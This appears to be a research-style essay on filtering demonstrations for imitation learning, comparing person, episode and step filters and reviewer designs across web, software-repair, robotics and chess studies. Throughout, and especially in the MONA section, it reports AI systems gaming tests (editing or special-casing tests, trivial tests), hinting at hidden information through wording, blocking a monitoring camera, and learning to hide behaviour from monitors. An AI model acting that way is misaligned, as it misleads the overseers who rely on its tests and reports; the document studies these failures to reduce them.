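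*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the procedure. The model answers under an instruction that discourages misbehavior, then trains on those answers as if they had been given under an instruction that allowed it. This made models less likely to write special cases for wrong tests, overwrite the code that evaluates them, or flatter users. Both experiments suggest that an imitator learns from how the demonstrator's behavior differed from what the situation seemed to require.

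Recordings of people can have the same gap. If a manager tells programmers to get the tests passing whatever it takes, and the log omits that instruction, the imitator is trained on recordings of people who keep returning to the test file for no apparent reason. Dana opened the test file at step 12 and closed it without changing anything, so a check for edited tests would keep her episode. If many people do the same, an imitator may learn to open the test file whenever a repair is difficult. No one has yet measured whether this leads to more cheating when the demonstrators are human.

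A tendency can survive filtering in a more hidden way through subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. The effect appears to depend on the two models sharing a base model, so that the text carries patterns that only a closely related model absorbs. The researchers who worked with GPT-4o-mini therefore also trained other models on its answers. Those models were affected too, so the researchers concluded that subliminal learning couldn't explain the whole effect, although it may have contributed to the especially strong result in GPT-4o-mini itself.

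Human demonstrators don't share a base model with the imitator, so this mechanism probably doesn't apply to what they type themselves. It could apply if they paste in answers from an AI model closely related to the one in training, which is a reason to record where each passage came from. The imitator can still learn a demonstrator's visible habits. If the developer in the ten-person example deletes only the episodes with edited tests, the exploiter's 40 honest repairs stay in the data, along with any habits that person shows before deciding whether to cheat.

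## Rejecting single steps: methods and measured gains

An episode has one outcome, but imitation trains the model one step at a time. Dana's repair passed, so an episode filter keeps all twenty of her steps, including step 6, where she deleted a line the program needed. If she had run out of time at step 16, the filter would have discarded every step, including the useful first one, where she read the error message. A step filter can reject the bad step and keep the useful one in either case.

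### Why the outcome is a poor label for a step

An outcome filter makes a mistake less common only to the extent that the mistake causes attempts to fail. Suppose somebody deletes a needed line in 10% of attempts, and 60% of those attempts still pass, compared with 66.3% of all attempts. The deletion then appears in 10% × 60/66.3, or about 9%, of the kept episodes. Competent people notice and correct most of their mistakes, so the filter hardly changes how common those mistakes are.

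Filtering by episode also discards acceptable steps from failed episodes. The 337 failures in the ten-person example contain 6,740 steps. If two bad steps caused each failure, the episode filter deletes 6,066 acceptable steps to remove 674 bad ones.

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) recorded an OpenAI agent operating a web browser, then had another model, o4-mini, grade every step of the successful episodes. It rated fewer than half of those steps correct. The grader marked an action down if a better one was available, so some of the rejected steps were merely inefficient.

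*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen et al., 2026) trained models to repair software by imitating a stronger model, using data that included about 14,100 successful repairs. Adding about 4,000 failed attempts that had at least found the right file raised the share of test problems solved from 41.0% to 42.2%. The extra volume of data may explain part of that gain, but a filter that kept only successful repairs would have removed all of these failed attempts.

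### What masking does

Developers of language-model agents usually mask a rejected step instead of cutting it out. Let mₜ be 1 if the reviewer accepts step t and 0 if not. Training then maximizes

Σ mₜ · log π(aₜ | task, steps 1 to t − 1, current situation),

summed over the steps of each episode. He and colleagues set mₜ to 1 when o4-mini gives the step more than 5 points out of 10. For Dana's recording, the sum has nineteen terms, and those for steps 7 to 20 still include the deletion in the history that the model reads.

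If the developer cut step 6 out of the log instead, the line would disappear between steps 5 and 7 with no action to explain it, and the model would learn from a history that never happened. When the model later works by itself, it will read its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. For this reason, He and colleagues keep rejected steps in the context, so the model trains on realistic histories and can learn to recover.

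Masking doesn't penalize the rejected action. The model learns that step from other people who reached the same screen. If nobody else did, its behavior there depends on similar situations and on its earlier training, which may have included the same mistake.

Robot researchers more often speak of deleting steps, but the effect can be much the same. In *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), each training example pairs an action with the situation and, for models that use history, with what the robot saw beforehand. Deleting an example means the model no longer learns to imitate that action, but the scenes around it can still appear in the history of later examples.

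### Gains on recordings of AI agents

For WebSTAR, the OpenAI agent made 16 attempts at each of 1,326 web tasks, with up to 100 steps per attempt. GPT-4o judged 13,338 attempts successful, and He and colleagues kept only those. In their main comparison, they trained one model on 97,000 steps from successful attempts and another on only the 46,000 of those steps that o4-mini had accepted. With less than half the training data, the second model averaged 39.6% success on tasks from ten websites, compared with 29.9% for the first, and did better on every site.

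They also ran a larger test in which a model with 7 billion parameters tried each task four times. Step filtering raised its success rate on the same websites from 32.6% to 43.4%, each with a margin of error under 4 points. That closed about 30% of the gap to the agent it was imitating, which succeeded 69.2% of the time. On two other collections of web tasks, success rose from 14.8% to 17.2% and from 12.3% to 17.0%. He and colleagues describe their improvements as statistically significant, but the margins here are 4 to 6 points and the ranges overlap, so these results are weaker evidence than the main test.

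Using a filter mattered more than how strict it was. With 100,000 training steps in every case, the success rate was 29.7% with a cutoff of 2 points, 40.2% with a cutoff of 4, and between 41.3% and 43.3% with cutoffs of 5, 6 and 8. A developer who wants to stay close to the recorded behavior can therefore choose a fairly lenient cutoff with little loss in success rate. Strict cutoffs also require many more recordings to produce the same amount of training data.

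Tao and colleagues used a much simpler reviewer for SWE-Lego, a text search for error messages from the computer. They masked the response that caused each error. The paper's description of the method exempts errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, because a programmer who reproduces a bug wants to see the program fail. However, the introduction lists failing tests among the errors that the method masks.

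On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 problems, masking raised the share of solved problems from 40.2% to 42.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 50.4% to 52.6% for one with 32 billion. These gains amount to 10 and 11 more solved problems. Both models had also trained on easy tasks before hard ones. Without that ordering, masking added 2.4 and 3.0 points. The fact that masking helped both models is better evidence than the size of either gain.

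A search for error messages catches a mistyped command, but it would miss Dana's deletion, which produced no error at the time, and an edited test, since the edit is meant to stop the errors. Tao and colleagues dealt with cheating separately. They removed the parts of each project's history that could reveal the correct repair, since the recorded agent had sometimes looked it up there. They also dropped about 500 low-quality passes, such as those that had modified the tests, and the share of solved problems rose from 40.4% to 41.0%.

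The gain from step filtering was several times larger in WebSTAR than in SWE-Lego. WebSTAR's grader rejected more than half of the steps, while SWE-Lego's text search targeted a narrow class of errors. The tasks and models also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from using a grader instead of a text search.

### Gains on human demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tested step filtering mostly on robot demonstrations given by people, and their method needs no human or AI reviewer. They trained a model to estimate the time between two camera images from the same episode. The filter applies this model to two-second stretches of each recording. If the model estimates that the images at the start and end of a stretch are only half a second apart, the robot has lost 1.5 seconds, and the filter counts that loss against all the steps in the stretch.

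Half of a step's final score comes from the average score of its whole episode. Zhang and colleagues reason that a careless operator affects every action in a demonstration, so the episode's average is a rough measure of the operator. Without this half, success on a simulated task of moving a can fell from 87.3% to 81.3%, and success also fell on the three other tasks they checked.

The method also deletes near-duplicates, meaning stretches whose video and actions almost match those of another stretch. This makes common behavior rarer in the data, even when nothing is wrong with it. Deleting near-duplicates alone helped less than deleting slow stretches, and doing both worked best.

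The table compares these results with those for AI agents. The gains are in percentage points of success.

| Study | Who acted in the recordings | Step filter compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, ten websites | An AI agent | All steps of successful episodes | 9.7 |
| Tao and colleagues, software repair | An AI agent | All steps of the same episodes | 2.0 and 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, robomimic | People | All the data | 5.4 |
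| Zhang and colleagues, Open X-Embodiment | Mostly people | All the data | 8.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Sirius-Fleet | A robot, with people stepping in | All the data | 32.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Sirius-Fleet | A robot, with people stepping in | An episode filter | 19.2 |

The largest gains come from Sirius-Fleet, a set of 1,500 robot attempts in which people took over when needed. A single episode can contain both the robot's mistake and a person's correction, so its quality varies from step to step. DemInf, a competing episode filter, ranks whole episodes by how well situations and actions predict each other across the dataset, so it must keep or drop the mistake and the correction together.

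On robomimic, the step filter did no better than DemInf. The skill of robomimic's operators varied from pair to pair, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes whole episodes a good unit for filtering. The step filter did 3.5 points better on average than Re-Mix, which reweights entire datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose their cutoffs based on results on robomimic and Open X-Embodiment, which probably inflates the scores on those two but not on Sirius-Fleet.

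None of these experiments includes a person filter. Zhang and colleagues used robomimic's recordings, for which Mandlekar and colleagues had measured the effect of dropping operators, but the two sets of results can't be combined to compare person, episode and step filters because the setups clearly differed. On the Square task, the filtered imitator in *SCIZOR* succeeded 37.2% of the time, while robomimic's plain imitator reached 52.7% with no filter.

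### How OpenCUA treats human mistakes

The closest counterpart to WebSTAR for human demonstrations is *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded people using their own computers. Its dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, from more than 600 annotators. Unlike earlier projects, *OPENCUA* did not require demonstrations to be free of errors, because a model trained without examples of mistakes has little chance to learn how to detect them.

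A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reviews each step. It compares the screen before and after the action and checks whether the action was correct and necessary. If not, it writes down the reason, and the step doesn't count in training. If the step was correct, the model describes what changed. Another call to the same model uses these notes and the earlier actions to write the reasoning behind the next step. The imitator learns this reasoning along with the action.

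OpenCUA therefore annotates a faulty step and excludes it from the steps the model learns to imitate. The faulty step seems to stay in the history, as with masking, since the reasoning for later steps draws on the earlier notes. In one of the project's examples, a model recognizes and corrects its previous mistake.

With this kind of reasoning, a model trained on 17,000 recordings completed 15.3% of the tasks in a test of computer use, compared with 11.5% for the shorter reasoning of an earlier method. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the gain came from better self-correction. Their comparison changed both the written reasoning and the treatment of faulty steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting steps.

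### Recoveries

Real imitators trained with masking still make mistakes, and in long tasks they make them often. A model that goes wrong at 1% of its steps makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step attempts. What happens next depends on whether the training data show anyone recovering from a similar situation. A perfect imitator would have little use for these recoveries, because it would never make the rejected mistakes.

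Wang, Chen and colleagues describe this problem in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on REAL-I, a competition held at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The teams trained two-armed humanoid robots for industrial tasks such as placing bottles on a conveyor belt. They could use only the organizers' demonstrations, so they couldn't replace a bad recording with a better one.

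The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, dropped the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of its roughly 100 demonstrations from the final's location. The short ones were often incomplete, and the long ones often contained hesitation or periods when the robot was stuck. The team knew long episodes can also contain recoveries, but judged these too rare to make up for the bad behavior before them. A model trained on the whole episode might learn to get stuck more readily than to recover.

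NUS-CLEAR used the dropped episodes to choose among versions of its model saved during training. It tested how well each version predicted the actions in those episodes and used the one with the smallest error. Because the dropped episodes contained unusual situations and recoveries, a rising error on them was a sign that the model was losing abilities it had gained from earlier training on more data.

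The runner-up, RCL-Lab, did no filtering and scored 69.1 points to NUS-CLEAR's 71.0. The two teams started from different pretrained models and trained them differently, so the 1.9-point gap gives almost no information about the filter's effect.

A third team, Deeptouch.ai, used length for nearly the opposite purpose. In one task, the robot had to turn over parcels that lay label down, and demonstrations with this extra movement took longer. The team took the longer half of the demonstrations, narrowed them down by gripper movement, checked them by hand and showed the selected ones to the model twice as often. Length alone therefore doesn't distinguish hesitation from a rare and necessary skill.

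Recoveries were also most obviously missing for parcel turning. Soft parcels slip and bend, so a turn could stop halfway and leave the parcel in a position that was rare in the demonstrations. The robot's next action was then less reliable and could make matters worse. Wang and colleagues propose labeling short segments as progress, mistake or recovery, then removing only the mistakes. NUS-CLEAR had considered such labels but lacked the time to make them, and none of the three teams described in the report tested the idea.

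Whether a step filter keeps recoveries depends on its rule. The instructions for WebSTAR's grader tell it to give more than 5 points to an action that fixes an earlier mistake, so a recovery should pass. SCIZOR's score for a step also includes a fading share of the scores of earlier steps, so a quick recovery from a fumble can have part of the fumble's bad score added to its own, and the filter may delete it.

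### Filtering episodes before steps

The projects with AI-generated recordings filter episodes first and then steps. About 63% of WebSTAR's episodes pass its outcome check, and about 47% of the steps in the compared sample pass its grader, so it keeps roughly 30% of the steps if failed episodes are about as long as successful ones. SWE-Lego selects episodes and then masks errors, but it also keeps failed episodes that found the right file. For OpenCUA's human recordings, people check every task for clarity, variety and difficulty, and the language model then reviews the steps.

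Grading steps can take up to 100 model calls per episode, and this cost is one reason for the order. To make grading cheaper, He and colleagues trained a small model to copy o4-mini's grades. In a separate comparison on the ten websites, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation succeeded 27.0% of the time without step filtering, 35.4% with the small grader and 38.4% with o4-mini.

*Iris* (2026), a report by the AllSpark Team on two AI agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web, describes a more cautious second stage. The recordings again come from a stronger model. The episode filter keeps only recordings that reach a correct answer, include a minimum number of searches and don't get stuck in a loop. It detects loops by compressing the text, because repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary writing.

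A language model then marks each remaining turn (a piece of reasoning and the search it leads to) to keep or mask. The developers first had this model criticize a sample of recordings without set criteria, then turned the faults it kept finding into fixed criteria. They masked at most 10% of the turns in any episode, because a search that looks wasteful by itself is often reasonable exploration.

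The cap limits how much of one episode the reviewer can remove, but it limits the density ratio in a particular situation less tightly. In a 20-step task, masking one step removes only 5% of the episode, well within the cap. If the reviewer rejects what nine people in ten do at that step, the tenth person's behavior there still becomes ten times as likely.

If the developer deletes failed episodes before masking steps, the edits the reviewer misses also make up a larger share of the remaining actions at the critical step. In the ten-person example, suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the edited tests. If the developer masks steps in all 1,000 episodes, 5.8 edits remain on average among about 948 actions at that step, or 0.6%. If the developer deletes the failures first, the same 5.8 edits remain among about 611 actions, or 0.95%.

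## What a step reviewer selects for

A step filter can work without the episode's outcome, but it requires a judgment of every action. The reviewer may be a person, a language model or a simple program, and its judgments determine which behavior becomes more common. These judgments replace the test result that an episode filter would use. Like that result, they are a proxy, and they can be wrong in different ways.

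### Permission, foresight and hindsight

A reviewer can ask whether the rules allow a step (permission), whether it was sensible given what the demonstrator knew at the time (foresight), or whether it helped the final result (hindsight). The table applies these questions to Dana's repair, with a passing test as the final result.

| Step | Permission | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error message | Accept | Accept | Accept |
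| Deletes a line the program needs | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Looks at the test file and closes it | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Changes the expected price (Dana didn't do this) | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Judging steps by whether they were permitted changes the data least, because most clumsy actions break no rule. But it catches only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to forbid.

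Hindsight brings outcome selection back in. Suppose a reviewer accepts each step with a probability equal to the chance that the tests eventually pass after it, so that w(s,a) = Q(s,a). The share of human actions accepted in a situation, Z(s), is then the average chance of passing there, V(s). The imitator learns

π₀(a|s)·w(s,a)/Z(s) = π₀(a|s)·Q(s,a)/V(s),

which is exactly what it learns when the developer deletes failed episodes. In the ten-person example, this reviewer raises the share of edits from 5.8% to 8.75%, just as the episode filter did.

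A reviewer who accurately predicts the chance of a pass, without seeing how the episode ended, gets the same result. Judging steps without seeing the ending therefore protects against edited tests only if the reviewer cares whether the program works, not just whether the tests pass.

### A grader that looks for a better step

The grader in WebSTAR, the language model o4-mini, can't see what happened after a step. He and colleagues give it the task, the earlier actions, recent screenshots and an enlarged view of the spot where the agent is about to act. It then works in four stages:

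1. It describes the screen.
2. It restates the proposed action in plain words and judges whether it helps with the task.
3. It proposes alternative actions and imagines how each would turn out.
4. It gives a score from 0 to 10. Zero means certain failure or an irreversible error, and 10 means certain success with no better action available.

The grader's instructions cap the score at 5 if the action misses its target or doesn't help, and at 6 if any alternative is strictly better. For example, when the answer is already on the screen, scrolling down is strictly worse than reporting it. The filter keeps steps that score above 5, so a step with a better alternative can pass with a 6. But the instructions also describe a 5 as a step that a better one may outperform, so the same step can get a 5 and be dropped. They mention permission only in passing, telling the grader to consider whether the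 step "obeys constraints".

A reviewer who looks for a better alternative to each step pulls the data toward their own preferences, and even a small preference can have a large effect. With Russo's two nearly equal slot-machine arms, an episode filter led the imitator to choose the better arm only 50.5% of the time. If a reviewer who knew the odds rejected every pull of the worse arm, the imitator would choose the better one every time. Similarly, in software repair, a reviewer's slight preference for going straight to the faulty line could remove the habit of reading the whole file first from the data.

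He and colleagues compared the grader with a person on 100 steps, and the two agreed on 73. The grader rejected 16 of the 52 steps that the person accepted, and accepted 11 of the 48 that the person rejected. Most of the disagreement came from exploratory steps that weren't wrong, which the grader judged more harshly than the person did. When the grader scored 230 steps five times each, the scores varied by only 0.81 points on average, so grading again would mostly repeat these preferences.

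Outcomes also influenced the choice of grader. He and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions many times, looking for the version that gave the most consistent performance in the trained models. Another language model measured performance by judging whether tasks succeeded.

### How often reviewers are right

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, checks AI reviewers against human verdicts on 346 steps that AI agents took in ordinary desktop software. Annotators labeled 182 good and 164 bad, based on whether each step raised or lowered the chance that the whole task would succeed. This criterion is close to the hindsight question, except that a task didn't count as a success if the agent caused harmful side effects. The annotators chose good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable, so reviewers probably do better on everyday steps.

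The best single model, GLM-4.5V, judged 67.9% of the steps correctly. It saw only the episode up to the step it was judging, and it accepted 89% of the good steps and 55% of the bad ones. With a different prompt that showed it the whole episode, it accepted 66% of the good steps and 32% of the bad ones. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but the team's explanation is that some harmful steps look reasonable until the reviewer sees what follows. Seeing the whole episode therefore has an advantage, even though it can lead the reviewer to judge steps by the outcome.

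The team got more reliable verdicts by accepting a step only if three reviewers, made from two models and two prompts, all approved it. This rule accepted about 12% of the bad steps but only 49% of the good ones.

Some automatic scores take much less work to compute because they use only the recorded actions, such as how smoothly a robot arm moves. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (June 2026), Bedi tested seven scores, five based only on actions and two that also used the arm's path. In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations by making the gripper open partway and drop the object. Bedi then ranked whole demonstrations by each score and trained an imitator on 150 of the highest-ranked.

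The table shows how often each score ranked a sound demonstration above a spoiled one (50% is chance) and how often the resulting imitator succeeded.

| Score | What it examines | Sound ranked above spoiled | Imitator's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of movement | Actions only | 24% | 27.3% |
| Unusual action statistics | Actions only | 54% | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the typical path | Path of the arm | 76% | 37.3% |
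| Distance from the most similar demonstrations | Actions and path | 86% | 48.0% |
| No filtering | Nothing | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | The hidden labels | 100% | 62.7% |

The smoothness score rated the spoiled demonstrations higher than the clean ones. None of the five action-only scores clearly improved on leaving the data alone, and even the best score recovered less than half of the loss. The two path-based scores detected spoiled demonstrations about equally well, but their imitators' success rates differed by almost 11 points. Bedi concludes that developers should judge a filter by the policy it produces.

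The study covers one simple simulation with three runs per condition. Filtering by smoothness did worse than no filtering, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Bedi also chose a defect that hardly shows in the actions alone, which partly explains the poor results of the action-only scores. However, an edited test is similarly hard to spot, because changing one number in a file looks like any other edit unless the reviewer checks which file it is in. The best-performing score is also lower for demonstrations with no close neighbors, which could include rare but honest methods.

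### Why some errors cost more than others

A step reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a reviewer accepts all 58 edited tests in the thousand repairs and judges every other step correctly. It is 99.7% accurate over the 20,000 steps but removes none of the cheating.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure how much depends on each step. They call a situation critical if a small error there can greatly reduce the chance of success. When a robot stacks cubes, for example, the moment just before it grasps a cube is critical, although nothing much seems to be happening. The robot can usually correct an error of the same size made earlier, while it is reaching toward the cube. Their measure, called SCRIM, is

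C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a), taken over all allowed disturbances δ.

Here a is the demonstrator's action and δ is a small change to it. F is a learned score that rises as failure becomes more likely. The researchers estimate F by training a second program that tries to make the task fail by slightly disturbing the robot's movements.

Giving critical steps more weight in imitation raised average success across four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%, though peg insertion didn't improve. On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape, with 25 trials per result. Training on only the most critical quarter of the steps gave 54.0% success in simulation, more than training on all of them with equal weight.

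Equal error rates can therefore have very different effects. The imitator wastes some time putting lines back if a reviewer misses one in ten needless deletions, but it sometimes hands in a broken program if the reviewer misses one in ten edited tests. A developer with few human reviewers could use criticality to choose which steps those reviewers read. But criticality depends on how the developer defines success. If success means passing tests, the step where the test can be edited will score as critical only if small errors there make the tests fail.

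### The case for foresight

Supervision of steps instead of outcomes developed largely in work on mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. According to *MONA*, Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level supervision in 2022 to encourage good reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lightman's group found that models scoring each step perform significantly better than models scoring only the answer, especially at choosing the best of many solutions.

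Lightman's group needed people to label every step. A later method, Math-Shepherd, labels steps automatically by estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from each one. Its labels apply to single steps but still depend on what happened after them, so *MONA* rules out labels of this kind.

*MONA* is a reinforcement learning method that credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. A system trained with *MONA* can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful. The Google DeepMind researchers prove that such a system has no incentive to influence later rewards when it chooses an action, though it still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

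They compared *MONA* with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same supervision:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. The *MONA* model passed fewer of its own tests but did better on hidden, high-quality ones.
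- A language model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its summary. Nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, by design. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its wording, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The *MONA* model did not.
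- In a small grid world, the system was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With longer planning horizons, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. With *MONA*, it pushed in one.

Another loan experiment tested hindsight directly. The researchers let a frozen model finish each episode and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The exploit came back, with the system learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision.

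A developer can apply the same rule to human recordings by hiding the rest of the episode from the reviewer. A hindsight reviewer may approve a trivial test written early in the episode because the repair later passed, while a reviewer who sees only the test has to decide whether it checks anything. But the reviewer without hindsight will also accept some bad steps whose harm appears only later, as the results with GLM-4.5V suggest.

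Relying on foresight also limits performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers say that *MONA* would rarely, if ever, learn such a move. They don't recommend *MONA* for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

*MONA* also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that checks for the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Editing a test also takes one step, so a foresight reviewer removes it only by recognizing it as cheating. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

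### Filtering once and training repeatedly

A reviewer's mistakes do more damage when a system trains to maximize the reviewer's scores. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics problems, and compared two ways of using a model that scores each reasoning step. When they added the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well. In the second method, they used the scores only to choose which solutions to train on. They ranked the correct solutions to each problem by average step score and dropped the lowest.

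The table gives average accuracy on five sets of test problems.

| Model | Answer reward only | Step scores in the reward | Step scores as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

The filter did better in all three cases, but it also penalized solutions with too many steps, which directly discourages padding. The comparison therefore doesn't show that filtering alone prevents the problem.

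The step scores weren't very precise either. One model wrote 2,000 solutions before this training, and another language model found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining correct solutions were still flawed.

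Ye and colleagues filtered the model's new solutions throughout training. Filtering human recordings once gives the imitator less opportunity to exploit the reviewer, because the people acted before the reviewer judged them. The 1/Z(s) limit applies to any behavior the reviewer wrongly accepts, and the filter can't add behavior that nobody recorded.

If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same action, filtering a perfect imitator's output again changes nothing, because the first round already removed everything the reviewer rejects. Repetition matters when verdicts vary. Suppose a reviewer accepts every edited test but accepts each honest action with a 70% chance, at random each time. The odds of an edit then grow each round, as they do with a repeated episode filter, and edits exceed 50% after eight rounds. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the system tries actions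 that no person took and is rewarded for raising its score well above any cutoff.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that training a system on a monitor's signal may teach it to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. *MONA* compares this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Its loan experiment is only weak evidence for the effect, because when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hinted at nationality without stating it. They think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

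Demonstrators can also learn to satisfy a reviewer. If a developer pays them per accepted step and they keep recording after seeing the verdicts, their later recordings will contain more of whatever the reviewer accepts.

### Reviewers at the critical step

The table compares reviewers on the step in the ten-person example where 58 of 1,000 actions edit the test. The first two reviewers are invented. The next three use the acceptance rates from *CUARewardBench*, treating edits as bad steps and all other actions as good ones.

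| Reviewer | Edits accepted | Other actions accepted | Edits in the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the step is honest and sensible | 10% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Asks only whether the step brings a pass closer | 100% | 70% | 8.1% |
| GLM-4.5V, shown the episode so far | 55% | 89% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.5V, shown the whole episode | 32% | 66% | 2.9% |
| Three reviewers who must all agree | 12% | 49% | 1.5% |
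| Accepts only the surest way to a pass | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The reviewer in the second row does nearly as much harm as deleting failed episodes. The reviewer in the last row looks for better alternatives and counts only passing tests. Because editing the test guarantees a pass, this reviewer finds a better alternative to every honest action and rejects all 942.

Edits become a smaller share of the accepted steps only if the reviewer rejects them more often than other actions. A reviewer that rejects 20% of edits and 30% of everything else raises the share of edits from 5.8% to 6.6%. A strict reviewer can therefore make cheating more common if it rejects clumsy honest work more often than neat cheating.

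The reviewer in the first row catches 90% of the edits, more than any reviewer with a measured rate. That rate is realistic for edited tests, which a program can detect, but the measured rates may be a better guide for exploits that don't change the test file.

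## How human the filtered data remain

Even after a reviewer removes nearly every edited test, the remaining data may no longer show how people repair software. Data can be human in the sense that a person took every action, that a person carried out each sequence in full, or that the mix of people matches the population the developer recorded. Each filter preserves some of these properties and damages others.

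| Filter | Human actions | Human sequences | Human mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Kept | Kept | Narrowed to the chosen people |
| Episode | Kept | Kept in the recordings | Shifted toward people and tasks that succeed |
| Step | Kept | Lost in what the imitator learns | Shifted toward people the reviewer approves of |

If the developer in the ten-person example keeps only the two people with the most passes, every remaining repair is one that somebody carried out from start to finish. But the data no longer include the eight ordinary programmers, who made 80% of the recordings.

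Deleting failures hardly changes who is in the data, but it can change the mix of tasks a lot. If half of the repairs are easy and half are hard, and people complete 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, then 75% of the kept repairs are easy.

Filtering by step can teach a model a sequence of actions that no person carried out, even though people took each action. Suppose every programmer copies a database before changing it, and a reviewer rejects the copying as wasted effort but accepts the change. A model that imitates the remaining steps and relies on the current screen may then change the database without copying it first.

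### Chess as a test of likeness

Chess lets researchers measure how closely a model resembles people, because websites record every move together with the player's strength. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built nine models called Maia from games on Lichess, a free chess website. Each model learned from 12 million games in which both players had ratings in the same 100-point band, so the data were filtered by person, based on track record. The lowest band began at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and the average player on the site was rated about 1525.

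They tested the models on other games by counting how often a model's most likely move was the one the person played. Each Maia model they list did best on players in or near its own rating band, matching 50.8% to 52.9% of their moves. Stockfish and Leela, engines that look for the best move rather than the human one, matched at most 41% and 46% of moves, respectively.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later tested three of the nine models on weaker and stronger players. The table gives the share of moves each model predicted correctly.

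| Model's training band | Players up to 1600 | Players from 1600 to 2000 | Players over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |

Filtering by skill made each model resemble the chosen players more and the others less. The effect was moderate because much of chess doesn't depend on skill. The models trained on players rated around 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions.

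A band still contains many players with different habits. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one player's games improves the prediction of that player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but takes at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model is often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from prototype players and needs only about 20 games. Without such training, a band model blends its players' habits, so it can play a game that none of them would have played.

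A model trained on many people's games can also play better than those people. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia model trained on players rated around 1100 earned a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. One likely reason is that Maia plays the move it assigns the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that always picks the most common move plays the good one every time. This works like a step filter that keeps only the most common action. Each move is typical of players in that rating band, but a whole game is not, because it lacks their scattered mistakes.

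Later models train on players of all levels at once and receive the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia models, using the one nearest each player's rating, matched 51.6% of moves. Maia-2 matched 52.0%, the rival model Allie 55.9%, and the paper's own Maia-3 57.1%. Much of the recent gain came from better network designs and from showing the model earlier positions in the game. No model can approach 100%, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

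### Hurried moves

A model with a high matching score can still differ consistently from people. The Maia developers drop every position after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are noisy. This step filter depends on the situation instead of the quality of the move. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a model on data that include those positions and gave it the clock time as an input. When players had less than 5% of their time left, it matched their moves 4.92 percentage points more often than Maia-3. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which exclude hurried moves, the lead was 0.42 points.

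The two systems also differ in their other training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't measure the loss from filtering. When Dziwniel and Lu gave their model clock readings from randomly chosen positions, it lost 4.3 points of its 4.92-point lead, so most of the lead depended on correct clock readings.

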